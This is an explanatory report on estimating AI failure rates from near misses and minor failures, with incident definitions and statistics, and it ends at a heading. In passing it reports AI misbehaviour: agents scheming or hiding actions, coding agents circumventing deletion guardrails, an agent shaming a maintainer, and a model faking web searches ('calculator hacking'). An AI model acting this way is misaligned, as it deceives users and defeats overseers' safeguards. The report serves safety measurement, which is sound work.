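# Using Near Misses and Minor Failures to Estimate the Failure Rates of Deployed AI Systems

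## Failure rates, near misses and exposure

The failure rate of a deployed AI system is the expected number of failures per unit of use, such as a thousand conversations or a million miles of driving. The rate of the worst failures is hard to estimate because they are so rare that a few more or fewer cases change the estimate. Near misses and minor failures are far more common. Researchers in road traffic, aviation and nuclear power have long studied them in the hope of learning about accidents before many happen, and several groups now collect them for AI.

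These groups mostly publish counts, which are hard to interpret on their own. Suppose the number of reported AI harms doubles in a year. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, gives four possible reasons: the systems fail more often, people report more of the failures, people detect more of them, or deployment has doubled. A regulator would want to respond differently to each, but the count doesn't show which one applies.

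Real incident counts have risen at comparable speeds. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In a survey in the same report, however, the share of organisations that reported any AI incident stayed at 8% over those two years. Among the organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

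The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that gathers users' posts on the social network X about AI systems slipping out of their control, recorded a steeper rise. It logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double the June total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). But the size of the rise depends heavily on the starting month. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which runs the observatory, had already found 319 incidents in the month to 12 March. If the counting rules did not change in between, July was roughly a return to the level of early spring.

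### Basic terms

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard, a correction or luck. A *minor failure* caused little harm. A *serious failure* caused severe harm, and the term needs a stated threshold for severity. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists new database entries that include examples of all three. In a near miss in August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic. In a minor failure in May 2026, an AI system for reading out names reportedly skipped and misannounced graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona. A surgical navigation system allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke in 2023, which would be a serious failure if the threshold is life-threatening injury. Many events are harder to classify, and it is often unclear whether a run of bad outputs is one event or several.

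*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for a failure to occur. Miles, conversations and completed tasks are all possible units. The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure.

The *reporting probability* is the chance that someone detects a failure and that it ends up in the data. It is usually the product of several chances. Eastern Eye (2026) explains that, for the observatory, a user has to notice the incident, recognise it as significant and report it publicly. If users noticed half of all failures, recognised half of those as significant and posted one in fifty of the ones they recognised, the reporting probability would be 0.5%. The reporting probability also depends on the people who compile the data. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, because Atherton, who wrote the roundup, chose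 to work backwards through local coverage there. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harms occurred.

### How reports depend on failures

These quantities fit together in one relation:

expected reports = failure rate × exposure × reporting probability

In symbols, *R* = *λNp*, where *λ* is the failure rate, *N* the exposure and *p* the reporting probability. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both say that raw incident counts mix these three factors together. The equation covers only true reports, so it leaves out false ones, such as doctored screenshots, which add to the raw count even though no failure occurred.

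A hypothetical system performs a million tasks in its first year and fails once in every thousand. One failure in ten is reported, which makes 100 reports. In the second year there are 200 reports. At least three changes could explain the increase: the system performed twice as many tasks, it failed at twice the rate, or twice the share of its failures was reported.

| | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Tasks | Failures that occur | Share reported | Reports |
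|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, worse system | 2 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, more use | 1 | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, better reporting | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

A combination of the three explanations could also account for the increase. If the system failed half as often per use but people used it four times as much, reports would still double to 200 even though the system had improved.

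Shaffer Shane and colleagues made a partial attempt to separate the factors. They looked for "scheming-related" incidents, in which an AI system seemed to pursue goals its users did not want, to hide what it was doing, or both. Monthly incidents rose by a factor of 4.9 between October 2025 and March 2026, from 65 to 319. Over the same months, posts that appeared to discuss such behaviour rose by a factor of only 1.7, and general complaints about AI by 1.3. If the volume of posts discussing such behaviour is a fair guide to people's readiness to report, then dividing 4.9 by 1.7 removes the effect of reporting and leaves a factor of about 2.9. This remainder still combines the failure rate with exposure. It could arise because agents misbehaved more often or because nearly three times as many people were using the same agents. The correction may also be too large, since worse behaviour would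 give people more to post about.

### Chance variation in counts

Counts also vary by chance. The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which applies when events happen independently and at a constant rate. If the expected number of reports is *μ*, the probability of seeing exactly *k* is *e*^(−*μ*) *μ*^*k* / *k*!. The variance of the count equals *μ*, so its standard deviation is the square root of *μ*. A system with 100 expected reports a year will have between 90 and 110 in about two years out of three. If failures follow the Poisson model and each has the same independent chance *p* of entering the data, the number of reports also follows the model, with mean *λNp*.

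Chance is a poor explanation of the invented system's rise from 100 to 200, because the difference is nearly six standard deviations. But more reports will not show which of the three stories is true. The distribution of the count depends only on the product *λNp*, so a longer record makes the estimate of the product more precise but leaves its factors as uncertain as before. Information about exposure and reporting has to come from another source.

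Abraham and colleagues include exposure in their model as an offset. They set the logarithm of the expected count equal to the logarithm of exposure plus the logarithm of the rate, so the model estimates incidents per mile instead of per month. Their data on self-driving cars also allow a rough check of the Poisson model. The AI Incident Database had 75 such incidents over 128 months, or 0.59 a month. At that constant rate, about 56% of months should have no incidents, and 57% had none. This is a weak test because it doesn't account for changes in mileage.

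Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for AI systems. One faulty update can cause thousands of failures on the same day, which makes counts vary more than the Poisson model allows (overdispersion). For incidents involving deepfakes (synthetic images, video or audio of real people), Abraham and colleagues used a negative binomial model, which allows for the extra variation.

### The argument for using low-harm events

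The case for estimating failure rates from near misses and minor failures rests on four premises:

1. Low-harm events are frequent enough for a precise count.
2. Their frequency has a known, or at least a stable, link to the frequency of serious failures.
3. Analysts can avoid uneven reporting or correct for it.
4. Analysts can measure exposure in a unit that makes comparison fair.

Low-harm events are almost certainly common. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents with AI agents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. But databases built from media reports under-represent minor events, as Abraham and colleagues note. Incident scores can also be mistaken for measures of severity. Of the 698 incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found in five months, 516 received the lowest qualifying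 score, 5 out of 9, and only one received an 8. These scores rate the evidence for scheming, not the harm. In the incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code, which was unpleasant for the maintainer but far from catastrophic.

The argument's link to serious failures needs the most support. Shaffer Shane and colleagues detected no catastrophic incidents. They describe what they did find as *precursors*, events that could have developed into something serious. In one type of case, coding agents got around the guardrails meant to stop them deleting files, and users lost important files. They reason that similar behaviour in a military system or in critical infrastructure could be catastrophic. This argument from analogy is plausible, but the data contain no catastrophic cases, so nobody can use them to calculate how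 many deleted files correspond to one disaster, or to tell whether the two would rise and fall together. For example, a developer might stop the file deletions with a narrow fix that does nothing about the causes of worse failures.

The observatory's operators say that their total for 2026, more than 1,600 incidents by late summer, is probably an undercount. The undercount probably distorts comparisons because it is uneven. Eastern Eye notes that software developers posted most of the cases, so a failure in a coding tool is presumably much more likely to be included than an equally bad one in a payroll office. The count for the most recent year is also always incomplete, because editors of the AI Incident Database keep adding older cases. For self-driving cars, the average delay was 170 days.

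Exposure is easiest to measure for self-driving cars, where regulators can obtain the miles driven. In most other fields the figure is missing. Santoro gives the example of hiring, where nearly all large American employers use software to track applicants but do not have to disclose how many decisions AI influences. Even a good total can mislead if the *case mix* differs, meaning the mix of tasks, users and conditions for which a system is used. For example, a million miles on empty motorways carries different risks from a million miles in a city centre.

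### Three uses of an estimate

How much of this matters depends on what the estimate is for. A company may want the rate of minor failures for its own sake, for example to know how often its support chatbot quotes the wrong refund. The link to serious failures is then irrelevant, but the estimate requires actual values for both exposure and reporting probability, because *λ* = *R* / (*Np*). Suppose that in the first year of the invented example, the company knew only that between 5% and 20% of failures led to a report. Its 100 reports could then mean anywhere from 500 to 2,000 failures, a fourfold range, whereas the chance variation is about 10%.

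Comparing two systems, or one system in two periods, asks for less. Dividing one count by the other gives

*R*₂ / *R*₁ = (*λ*₂ / *λ*₁) × (*N*₂ / *N*₁) × (*p*₂ / *p*₁)

and if the reporting probability is the same on both sides, it drops out without anyone having to know it. Exposure has to be right only in proportion. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that stable biases cancel between periods, provided that the method of measurement stays fixed.

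In their main case, they considered conversations in which users in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how many were harmful, meaning that the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. From usage statistics and figures published by OpenAI, they estimated that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of about 1.7. Exposure, the number of all conversations in which users sought such support, rose from 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, even though recorded incidents grew sixfold.

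The fall is more credible than either percentage. The shares of bad replies come from OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations, so they are probably too high for ordinary ones. If they are too high by the same proportion in both years, the ratio between the years is still correct. The estimates also depend on the assumption that people use other companies' chatbots much as they use ChatGPT, and that those chatbots respond similarly. The data favour an improvement but do not establish one. With rough allowances for error, the model gave a weight of 59% to the conclusion that harm per conversation was falling while use grew, 10% to the conclusion that it was rising, and 32% to no classification.

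Predicting the absolute rate of serious failures is the most demanding use, and it needs all four premises. The simplest version multiplies the rate of precursors by the *escalation probability*, the chance that a precursor develops into a serious failure. With one precursor per thousand tasks and an escalation probability of one in ten thousand, there would be one serious failure in every ten million tasks. An absolute prediction requires a value for the escalation probability of the system in question, whereas a comparison of two systems' serious failure rates only requires that the probability be the same for both. If the value used is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the absolute prediction, however many precursors were counted.

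## Deciding what counts as one near miss or minor failure

Counting precursors requires one rule for which events to include and another for where one event ends and the next begins. The organisations that record AI failures have not agreed on either. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025.

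### Three working definitions

The OECD separates actual from potential harm. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an *AI incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, their rights, property, communities, the environment or the running of critical infrastructure. A *serious* incident involves a death or serious harm of another listed kind, and each jurisdiction may decide what is serious. An *AI hazard* is anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses and also risky features of a system's design or training, which are not events.

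The current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) puts harm and near harm in the same category, defining an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. An event counts as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is near harm, but it usually isn't if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. The editors file a danger that has not yet produced an event separately, as an "issue".

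Wei and Heim define incidents by their effects. An incident is either a *harm event*, which caused real-world harm, or a *near miss*, which could have caused harm but for whatever reason did not. They use "hazard" for a condition of the system, so they don't count a near miss as a hazard, whereas the OECD does. They also warn that their definition is not ready for practical use.

The choice of what counts as an incident can change the count several times over. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm. Counting only those that caused harm would have kept fewer than one in five reports.

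### Hard cases

The table applies the three definitions to five cases. Some entries are debatable because the published wording does not settle every case.

| Case | OECD | AI Incident Database | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer catches a false citation before filing | Hazard | Probably excluded, because the error stayed in a private draft | Near miss |
| A permission check stops an agent's destructive command | Hazard | Usually excluded, because a built-in safeguard worked | Near miss |
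| A clinician ignores a wrong medical suggestion | Hazard | Probably an issue or a product error, because nobody relied on it | Near miss |
| An agent stops on its own, but might not have on a rerun | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually excluded, because the system contained the event | Near miss, if other possible runs count |
| Nobody acts on a harmful answer | Hazard, or an incident if reading it caused psychological harm | Issue or product error, unless a concrete harm followed | Near miss, or a harm event if reading it caused harm |

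Whether the database counts the false citation depends on when someone catches it. The guide treats a voice-cloning scam as near harm if a bank employee stops the victim from transferring money, and a lawyer who checks a draft can prevent harm in a similar way. But by default the guide excludes errors that never get beyond private drafting. Once the lawyer has filed the document, the same error can qualify even if the court receives a correction.

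It is unclear whether the permission check is part of the AI system. Atherton and McGregor allow an "AI system" to include rules, human operators and workflows as well as the model, so a check that the customer's own operating system performs could be inside or outside it. This affects trends in the number of near-harm events. If a factory fits its robots with an automatic cut-off, events that used to count as near harm no longer meet the database's definition, even though the robots malfunction as often as before.

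It matters why the clinician ignored the medical suggestion. The clinician may have spotted the error, or may never read the software's suggestions, in which case the error posed little danger. A log that records only "suggestion rejected" looks the same either way.

The case of the agent that stops on its own is more specific to AI. Language models' outputs are usually partly random, so the same agent can behave differently in the same situation. A developer who has saved the situation can rerun it. If the agent deletes the files in 8 of 100 reruns, the original run had roughly an 8% chance of ending badly. This is better evidence than most near misses provide, because a near miss in medical care, for example, can't be rerun.

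A harmful answer can count as full harm even if nobody acts on it. In a study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues judged each conversation by the chatbot's replies, regardless of what the user did next.

People who apply such definitions to real cases often can't decide how to classify them. In one set of classifications on the AI Incident Database site, annotators marked 41 incidents as having caused harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown. Some of the unclear cases probably reflect thin news coverage more than a vague definition. But *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators for a related classification scheme continued to disagree even after repeated work on its definitions and examples.

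### Actual and potential severity

*Actual severity* is the harm an event caused, and *potential severity* is the harm it could have caused. The two can differ widely. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. One of their ten test cases was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. They rated its actual severity at 2 to 3 on a scale where 5 is catastrophic, and its potential severity at 4 to 5 if someone had exploited the weakness.

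Actual severity can be rated from what happened, but rating potential severity also requires judging what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a coding agent tries to delete a customer database and a permission check blocks it. The actual severity is nil. Without the check, the company would have had to restore the database from last night's backup and would have lost a few hours. If the backup had failed too, it would have lost all the data. The rater has to decide which safeguards to imagine failing and whether to rate the most likely outcome or the worst credible one, and the log of the blocked command doesn't determine either choice.

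The database's editors also judge what part the AI system played, by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Paeth and colleagues note that this question sometimes can't be answered. Gomez and colleagues, studying psychological harm from chatbots, couldn't answer it for any single conversation, so they grouped conversations with a shared root cause and judged the group as a whole. This helps a regulator decide whether to act, but it doesn't show how many conversations were harmful.

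Raters can at least use the same rule every year. For example, they might agree to rate what would most likely have happened if the safeguard that acted had failed and everything else had stayed the same. Any constant error in their ratings would then largely cancel in comparisons between years. If raters instead imagine the worst case one year and the most likely case the next, the number of "potentially serious" near misses will fall even if the system hasn't changed.

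Reporting forms do not always separate actual from potential severity. The OECD form in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) has one severity field, with options from "hazard" to "disaster". Someone reporting a robotaxi that bruised a pedestrian and could easily have killed them might tick only "incident", which would leave the potential severity unrecorded.

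### One fault or a million events

Suppose a faulty update makes a chatbot give the same wrong dosage advice in a million of the ten million conversations it holds that week. This can legitimately be counted as one fault or as a million events, but each count needs its own measure of exposure. The number of events per conversation, here one in ten, measures how likely users are to receive the bad advice. The number of faults per update measures how often the developer's releases go wrong. Dividing the single fault by ten million conversations gives a figure that means very little, because it would halve if twice as many people used the chatbot, even though each of them would be just as likely to get the wrong dose.

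Real faults can be hard to count too. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that a single problem in a system's development can cause whole classes of incidents. Their example is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI later suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem. Whether to count that as one fault or several is largely a matter of convention.

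In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) asked whether the AI Incident Database should treat every misidentification by a facial recognition system at a checkpoint as a separate incident. Because this would soon overwhelm the editors, they proposed letting editors file further incidents with the same system, the same causes and similar harms under the first one, as *variants*. The number of main entries is therefore closer to a count of kinds of failure than to a count of failures.

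Some harms don't divide naturally into separate incidents. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which families were wrongly accused of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record one incident or one for each family, and it is unclear when the harm began or ended. The current guide allows one entry for a whole campaign, such as a long-running disinformation operation, and another for a notable event within it, so adding up the entries would count some harm twice.

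The word "report" can mislead because in the AI Incident Database it means a source document, usually a news article, and one incident may have many. McGregor and colleagues counted more than 300 incidents and 2,000 reports in 2022, and Paeth and colleagues counted more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports by 2024. The number of incidents had therefore grown roughly 2.5-fold, while the number of reports had grown only about 1.5-fold.

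### Entries that cover thousands of people

A single entry can also describe harm to one person or to many thousands. For their self-harm study, Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm each matching entry in the database described. The estimates totaled 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

Both of the 2024 entries were individual suicides. The twelve from 2025 were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests in which chatbots had given bad answers, and three composite accounts of a wider problem. Two of the composites accounted for almost all of the increase. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as self-harm.

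Mengesha and colleagues ran a similar search in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news stories. They also removed the composites and duplicates there by hand.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| AI Incident Database: all matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AI Incident Database: estimated instances of harm | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | about 5,000- to 55,000-fold |
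| OECD monitor: all matching entries | 8 | 77 | about 10-fold |
| OECD monitor: individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

The count of individual cases is the most consistent of these, though it is tiny. The largest figures mix different units. OpenAI's statement was about users and the other assessment was about chatbot characters, but the study was about conversations in which a chatbot responded badly. A user who shows signs of suicidal thoughts may well have received a good answer. Most of the composites and safety tests would probably not be incidents under a strict reading of the database's current guide, which by default classifies studies of a general pattern as issues and excludes failures that occur only in testing.

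### Definitions that support a rate

A failure rate needs a definition that people can apply in the same way to every unit of exposure, including those in which nothing went wrong. None of the three definitions meets this condition as written. "Could plausibly lead to" and "could have" require investigators to judge circumstances that they learn about only in the few cases they examine. The OECD's definition of a serious incident comes closest when the harm is a death, because deaths are usually easy to recognise, but it also includes deaths that a system led to "indirectly", which leaves the cause open to dispute.

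The rules also have to stay the same over time. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as adaptive, with a growing set of rules for accepting reports. That is sensible for a collection meant to help people avoid repeating failures, since new kinds of failure keep appearing, but it makes the count for 2022 harder to compare with the count for 2026.

Narrower definitions, based on what the system did, work better. One example is "a task in which the agent issued at least one command to delete files outside its working folder, whether or not the command ran". Software can check the log of every task against this rule without anyone having to guess what would have happened next. Because the rule counts tasks, an agent that retries a blocked command twenty times in one task is counted once. The rule also includes blocked commands, which are among the easiest near misses for a developer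 to log and which the AI Incident Database usually leaves out.

Mengesha and colleagues offer a template that includes exposure in the definition: how many risk events occur in a given period among a given group that meets a given opportunity for harm? For the deletion example, the question becomes how many of the coding tasks in which the agent could delete files included such a command each month.

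The same approach suits the other hard cases, although some need human reviewers. A law firm could check the citations in a random sample of drafts, whether or not a lawyer had noticed a problem. A hospital could have specialists review a sample of both accepted and ignored suggestions. In each case the reviewers would count each error and record separately whether a safeguard stopped it, a person corrected it, or it did some harm. The total would then include both near misses and minor failures, so a new safeguard that turned some minor failures into near misses would not change it.

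Such definitions also include many events that were never dangerous. Deleting a temporary file outside the agent's folder counts as much as trying to wipe a customer database, unless the definition specifies which files matter.

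## How much precision frequent events give

When software can apply a rule to every task, as with the one about commands to delete files, it may find thousands of failures a week. That many failures can give a far more precise estimate of a failure rate than a handful of serious failures can. How much more precise depends on the number of failures and whether they happened independently.

### Margins of error for counts

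*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Poisson model is the typical choice for failure counts. Under this model, a count of *n* has a standard deviation of about √*n*, so its 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96√*n*, or 1.96/√*n* as a fraction of the count.

| Failures counted | Relative margin | 95% confidence interval for the expected count |
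|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±98% | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 100 | ±20% | 81 to 122 |
| 10,000 | ±2% | 9,800 to 10,200 |

The *confidence interval* is the range of expected counts that are reasonably compatible with the observed one. For small counts it is lopsided, and the simple formula is only a rough guide. McGill University's *intensity rates* (2022), a set of course notes, explains how to calculate exact limits. For an observed count of 4, the interval runs from 1.09, the expected count at which there is only a 2.5% chance of seeing 4 or more events, to 10.24, at which there is only a 2.5% chance of seeing 4 or fewer.

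Dividing both ends by the exposure gives an interval for the rate. Four failures in a million tasks therefore suggest a rate between 1.1 and 10.2 per million. For rare failures, the relative margin depends only on the number of failures, so a hundred failures give ±20% whether they occurred in 100,000 tasks or 100 million. If minor failures are 10,000 times as common as serious ones, their relative margin is a hundred times narrower in the same log.

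The interval expresses uncertainty about the underlying failure rate. A company that checks every task from last month knows exactly how many failed, but it still needs the interval to predict next month's failures or to judge whether a new version is better.

Small counts often produce striking ratios. The McGill notes reprint a 1989 newspaper story whose headline was about children born near a nuclear station at Douglas Point in Ontario, who had 3.5 times the normal rate of leukaemia. That ratio came from 2 cases where 0.57 would have been normal, and its interval ran from 0.4 to 12.6. Near another station, Pickering, 18 cases against an expected 12.8 gave a more precise ratio of 1.4, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.2.

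Some counts of AI incidents are just as small. In the self-harm study by Mengesha and colleagues, for example, individual cases rose from 2 to 6. If the expected number had been the same in both years, eight cases would split at least this unevenly about 29% of the time. The threefold rise is therefore weak evidence of any change, even before accounting for differences in reporting or exposure.

### Zero observed failures

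The most common count of serious failures is zero, for which 1.96/√*n* is undefined. If failures occur independently at a rate of *λ* per task, the chance of seeing none in *N* tasks is about *e*^(−*λN*). This chance falls to 5% when *λN* = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so any rate above about 3/*N* would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Zero failures in *N* tasks therefore gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*N* on the failure rate, a result known as the *rule of three*. This limit is one-sided. The two-sided 95% interval for the expected number of failures runs from 0 to 3.69.

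Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their operations had no deaths or complications. The same caution applies to a coding agent that has completed 10,000 tasks without wiping a customer's database. Its true rate of wiping databases could still be as high as one in 3,300 tasks, or about 300 a day if it ran a million tasks daily.

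The rule also shows how much testing a safety claim needs. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a million tasks, a developer needs three million tasks without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. Similar arithmetic explains why testing self-driving cars takes so many miles.

This assumes that the tests resemble real use and that someone would have noticed a failure. If reviewers detect only half of all failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/*N*. And if the 10,000 tasks all ran on test servers with no customer databases, the absence of failures is no evidence about how often the system would wipe a customer database in real use.

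The upper limit, 3/*N*, is also a poor best estimate because it is usually too high, while an estimate of zero is usually too low. Quigley, Bedford and Walls, in *Estimating Rate of Occurrence of Rare Events with Empirical Bayes*, give the example of an event that happens once in 20 years on average. There is a 60% chance that it won't happen in the first ten years, which would make the estimated rate zero. If it then happened in the eleventh year, the estimate would jump to 0.091 a year, nearly twice the true rate.

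*Jeffreys smoothing* gives a value in between. It estimates the rate from *K* failures in *N* trials as

(*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1)

which amounts to adding half a failure and half a success to the data. Zero failures in 10,000 tasks become an estimate of one in 20,000. With 100 failures the extra half hardly matters. In Bayesian terms, the formula is the average of the possible rates after starting from a particular standard prior (a distribution that represents belief before seeing the data) and updating it on the results.

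In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this smoothing at OpenAI to compare predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour by language models. They measured errors as ratios, and a ratio to zero is infinite or undefined. Smoothing solves this problem but can create misleading comparisons. If one system has no failures in 1,000 tasks and another has none in 100,000, their smoothed rates differ by a factor of 100 only because the second was tested more.

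The choice of prior also matters most when there are no failures. Laplace smoothing, (*K* + 1)/(*N* + 2), is another standard formula, and its estimate is about twice as high when *K* is zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends a prior based on what people know about the event.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that deliberately cautious figures can mislead when analysts combine them. Suppose an agent uses ten tools in every task, and each tool has passed 1,000 tests without a failure. The upper limit for each tool's failure rate is 0.3%, and adding the ten limits gives 3%. But if the ten failure rates added up to 3%, the tests would have produced about 30 failures instead of none. The correct upper limit for the sum is 0.3%.

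Data on similar events can improve the estimate. Quigley and colleagues studied 59 types of passenger train derailment in Britain. There had been 66 derailments in six years, but 54% of the types had not occurred. They estimated how much the rates varied across types, then took a weighted average of each type's observed rate and the overall rate, with a weight of about three quarters on the type's observed rate. For a type with no derailments, their figures imply a rate of around 2 per ten billion miles, roughly a tenth of the upper limit from the rule of three.

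A developer could treat dozens of categories of AI failure in the same way, but this would work only if the categories were similar enough that data on one helped estimate the rate of another. Pooling data on wrong refunds and rude replies might be reasonable, but neither is likely to help much in estimating how often databases are wiped. Atwood (2014) describes another option, splitting a system into parts that do have recorded failures and estimating each part separately.

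### Detecting a change in the rate

A developer often wants to know whether an update has made failures rarer. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Its *power* is the chance that it detects a real change, such as a 20% fall in the true failure rate, and 80% is a common target.

The calculation uses a convenient property of Poisson counts: the square root of the count has a variance of about ¼, whatever the expected count. The difference between the square roots of two independent counts therefore has a standard deviation of √½, or about 0.71. For 80% power at the 5% level, the expected difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations. If the old version has *μ* expected failures and the new one has 0.8*μ* in the same number of tasks, then

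√*μ* − √(0.8*μ*) = 2.80 × √½

*μ* = 3.92 / (1 − √0.8)² ≈ 352

The developer needs about 350 expected failures from the old version, which is the reference group, and would expect about 280 from the new one. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* rounds 3.92 up to 4, which gives 359 instead of about 350, and warns that such figures are only ballpark estimates.

| Fall in the rate | Expected failures in the reference group | Tasks per group at one failure per 1,000 | Tasks per group at one failure per million |
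|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 46,000 | 46 million |
| 20% | 352 | about 350,000 | about 350 million |
| 10% | 1,490 | about 1.5 million | about 1.5 billion |

For a system that performs a million tasks a day, 350,000 tasks take about eight hours and 350 million take almost a year. If the developer measured the rarer failure over only 100 million tasks per group, it would expect 100 failures before the update and 80 after. The test would have about a one in three chance of detecting the improvement.

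Developers who track many kinds of failure will also see some changes that are due only to chance. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. If none of the rates had changed between two models, separate tests at the 5% level would still produce one false alarm on average. The McGill notes describe a similar case, in which a Canadian school was reported in a newspaper because it had six pairs of identical twins among its 375 pupils. That is very unlikely for any particular school, but chance alone would produce two or three such schools in every thousand.

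### Overdispersion and shared faults

These calculations overstate precision when failures cluster and the counts are overdispersed. Clinical researchers face the same problem with repeated events such as asthma attacks, and *Sample size for comparing negative binomial rates in noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2017) describes it as common.

The *variance inflation factor*, *φ*, is the variance of the count divided by its mean, and it equals 1 for a Poisson count. The relative margin becomes 1.96√(*φ*/*n*), so *n* failures give the same precision as *n*/*φ* independent ones.

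Suppose an assistant has 90, 110, 70, 150 and 80 failures in five weeks of equal use. The mean is 100 and the variance is 1,000, so *φ* is 10. The 500 failures give about as much precision as 50 independent ones, so the margin for the underlying rate is ±28% instead of ±9%. The number of failures needed to detect a 20% fall also rises tenfold, to about 3,500. But five weeks are too few to estimate *φ* reliably. *Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates* (2026) points out that a wrong value can leave a study too small or needlessly large.

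A common way to model the extra variation is to let the rate itself vary from week to week. If the weekly rates follow a gamma distribution (a flexible distribution for positive quantities), the counts follow a *negative binomial* distribution. With an expected count of *μ*, its variance is *μ* + *αμ*², where *α* measures how much the rate varies. Dividing by *μ*² gives the relative variance:

1/*μ* + *α*

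Only the first term shrinks as failures accumulate. If *α* is 0.04, a week with 100 expected failures gives a margin of about ±44%, and a week with 10,000 gives ±39%. Under the Poisson model, the margin would have fallen from ±20% to ±2%. Logging more conversations in the same week barely narrows the margin, because the failure rate itself varies from week to week. A year of such weeks would bring the margin down to about ±5% if the weeks varied independently.

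Shared faults can greatly reduce the precision that a failure count gives. Suppose a system had 1,000 failures last year, all caused by 10 independent faults that each produced 100. The 95% interval for the expected number of faults is 4.8 to 18.4, so the interval for the expected number of failures is 480 to 1,840. If the 1,000 failures had been independent, it would be about 940 to 1,060. The variance inflation factor is 100, so the 1,000 failures give only as much information as 10 independent events.

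Faults of unequal size are worse. If one fault caused 910 of the failures and the other nine caused 10 each, the *effective number* of independent events is the square of the total divided by the sum of the squares:

1,000² / (910² + 9 × 10²) ≈ 1.2

The year's total would then depend mostly on whether that one large fault happened to occur.

Williams and colleagues describe a real behaviour that accounts for many failures. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 Thinking, which implies roughly 250 cases in a sample of about 700,000. Because the replies were sampled at random, the usual margin of about ±12% is valid for the two weeks they came from, even though the cases share a cause. The margin doesn't apply to the next model, because retraining could remove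 nearly all the cases at once or make them much more common.

A developer could count the faults themselves, which are more likely to be independent. This would make the Poisson model more realistic, but it would leave far fewer events to count, and the large counts were what made minor failures attractive.

### Updates to the model

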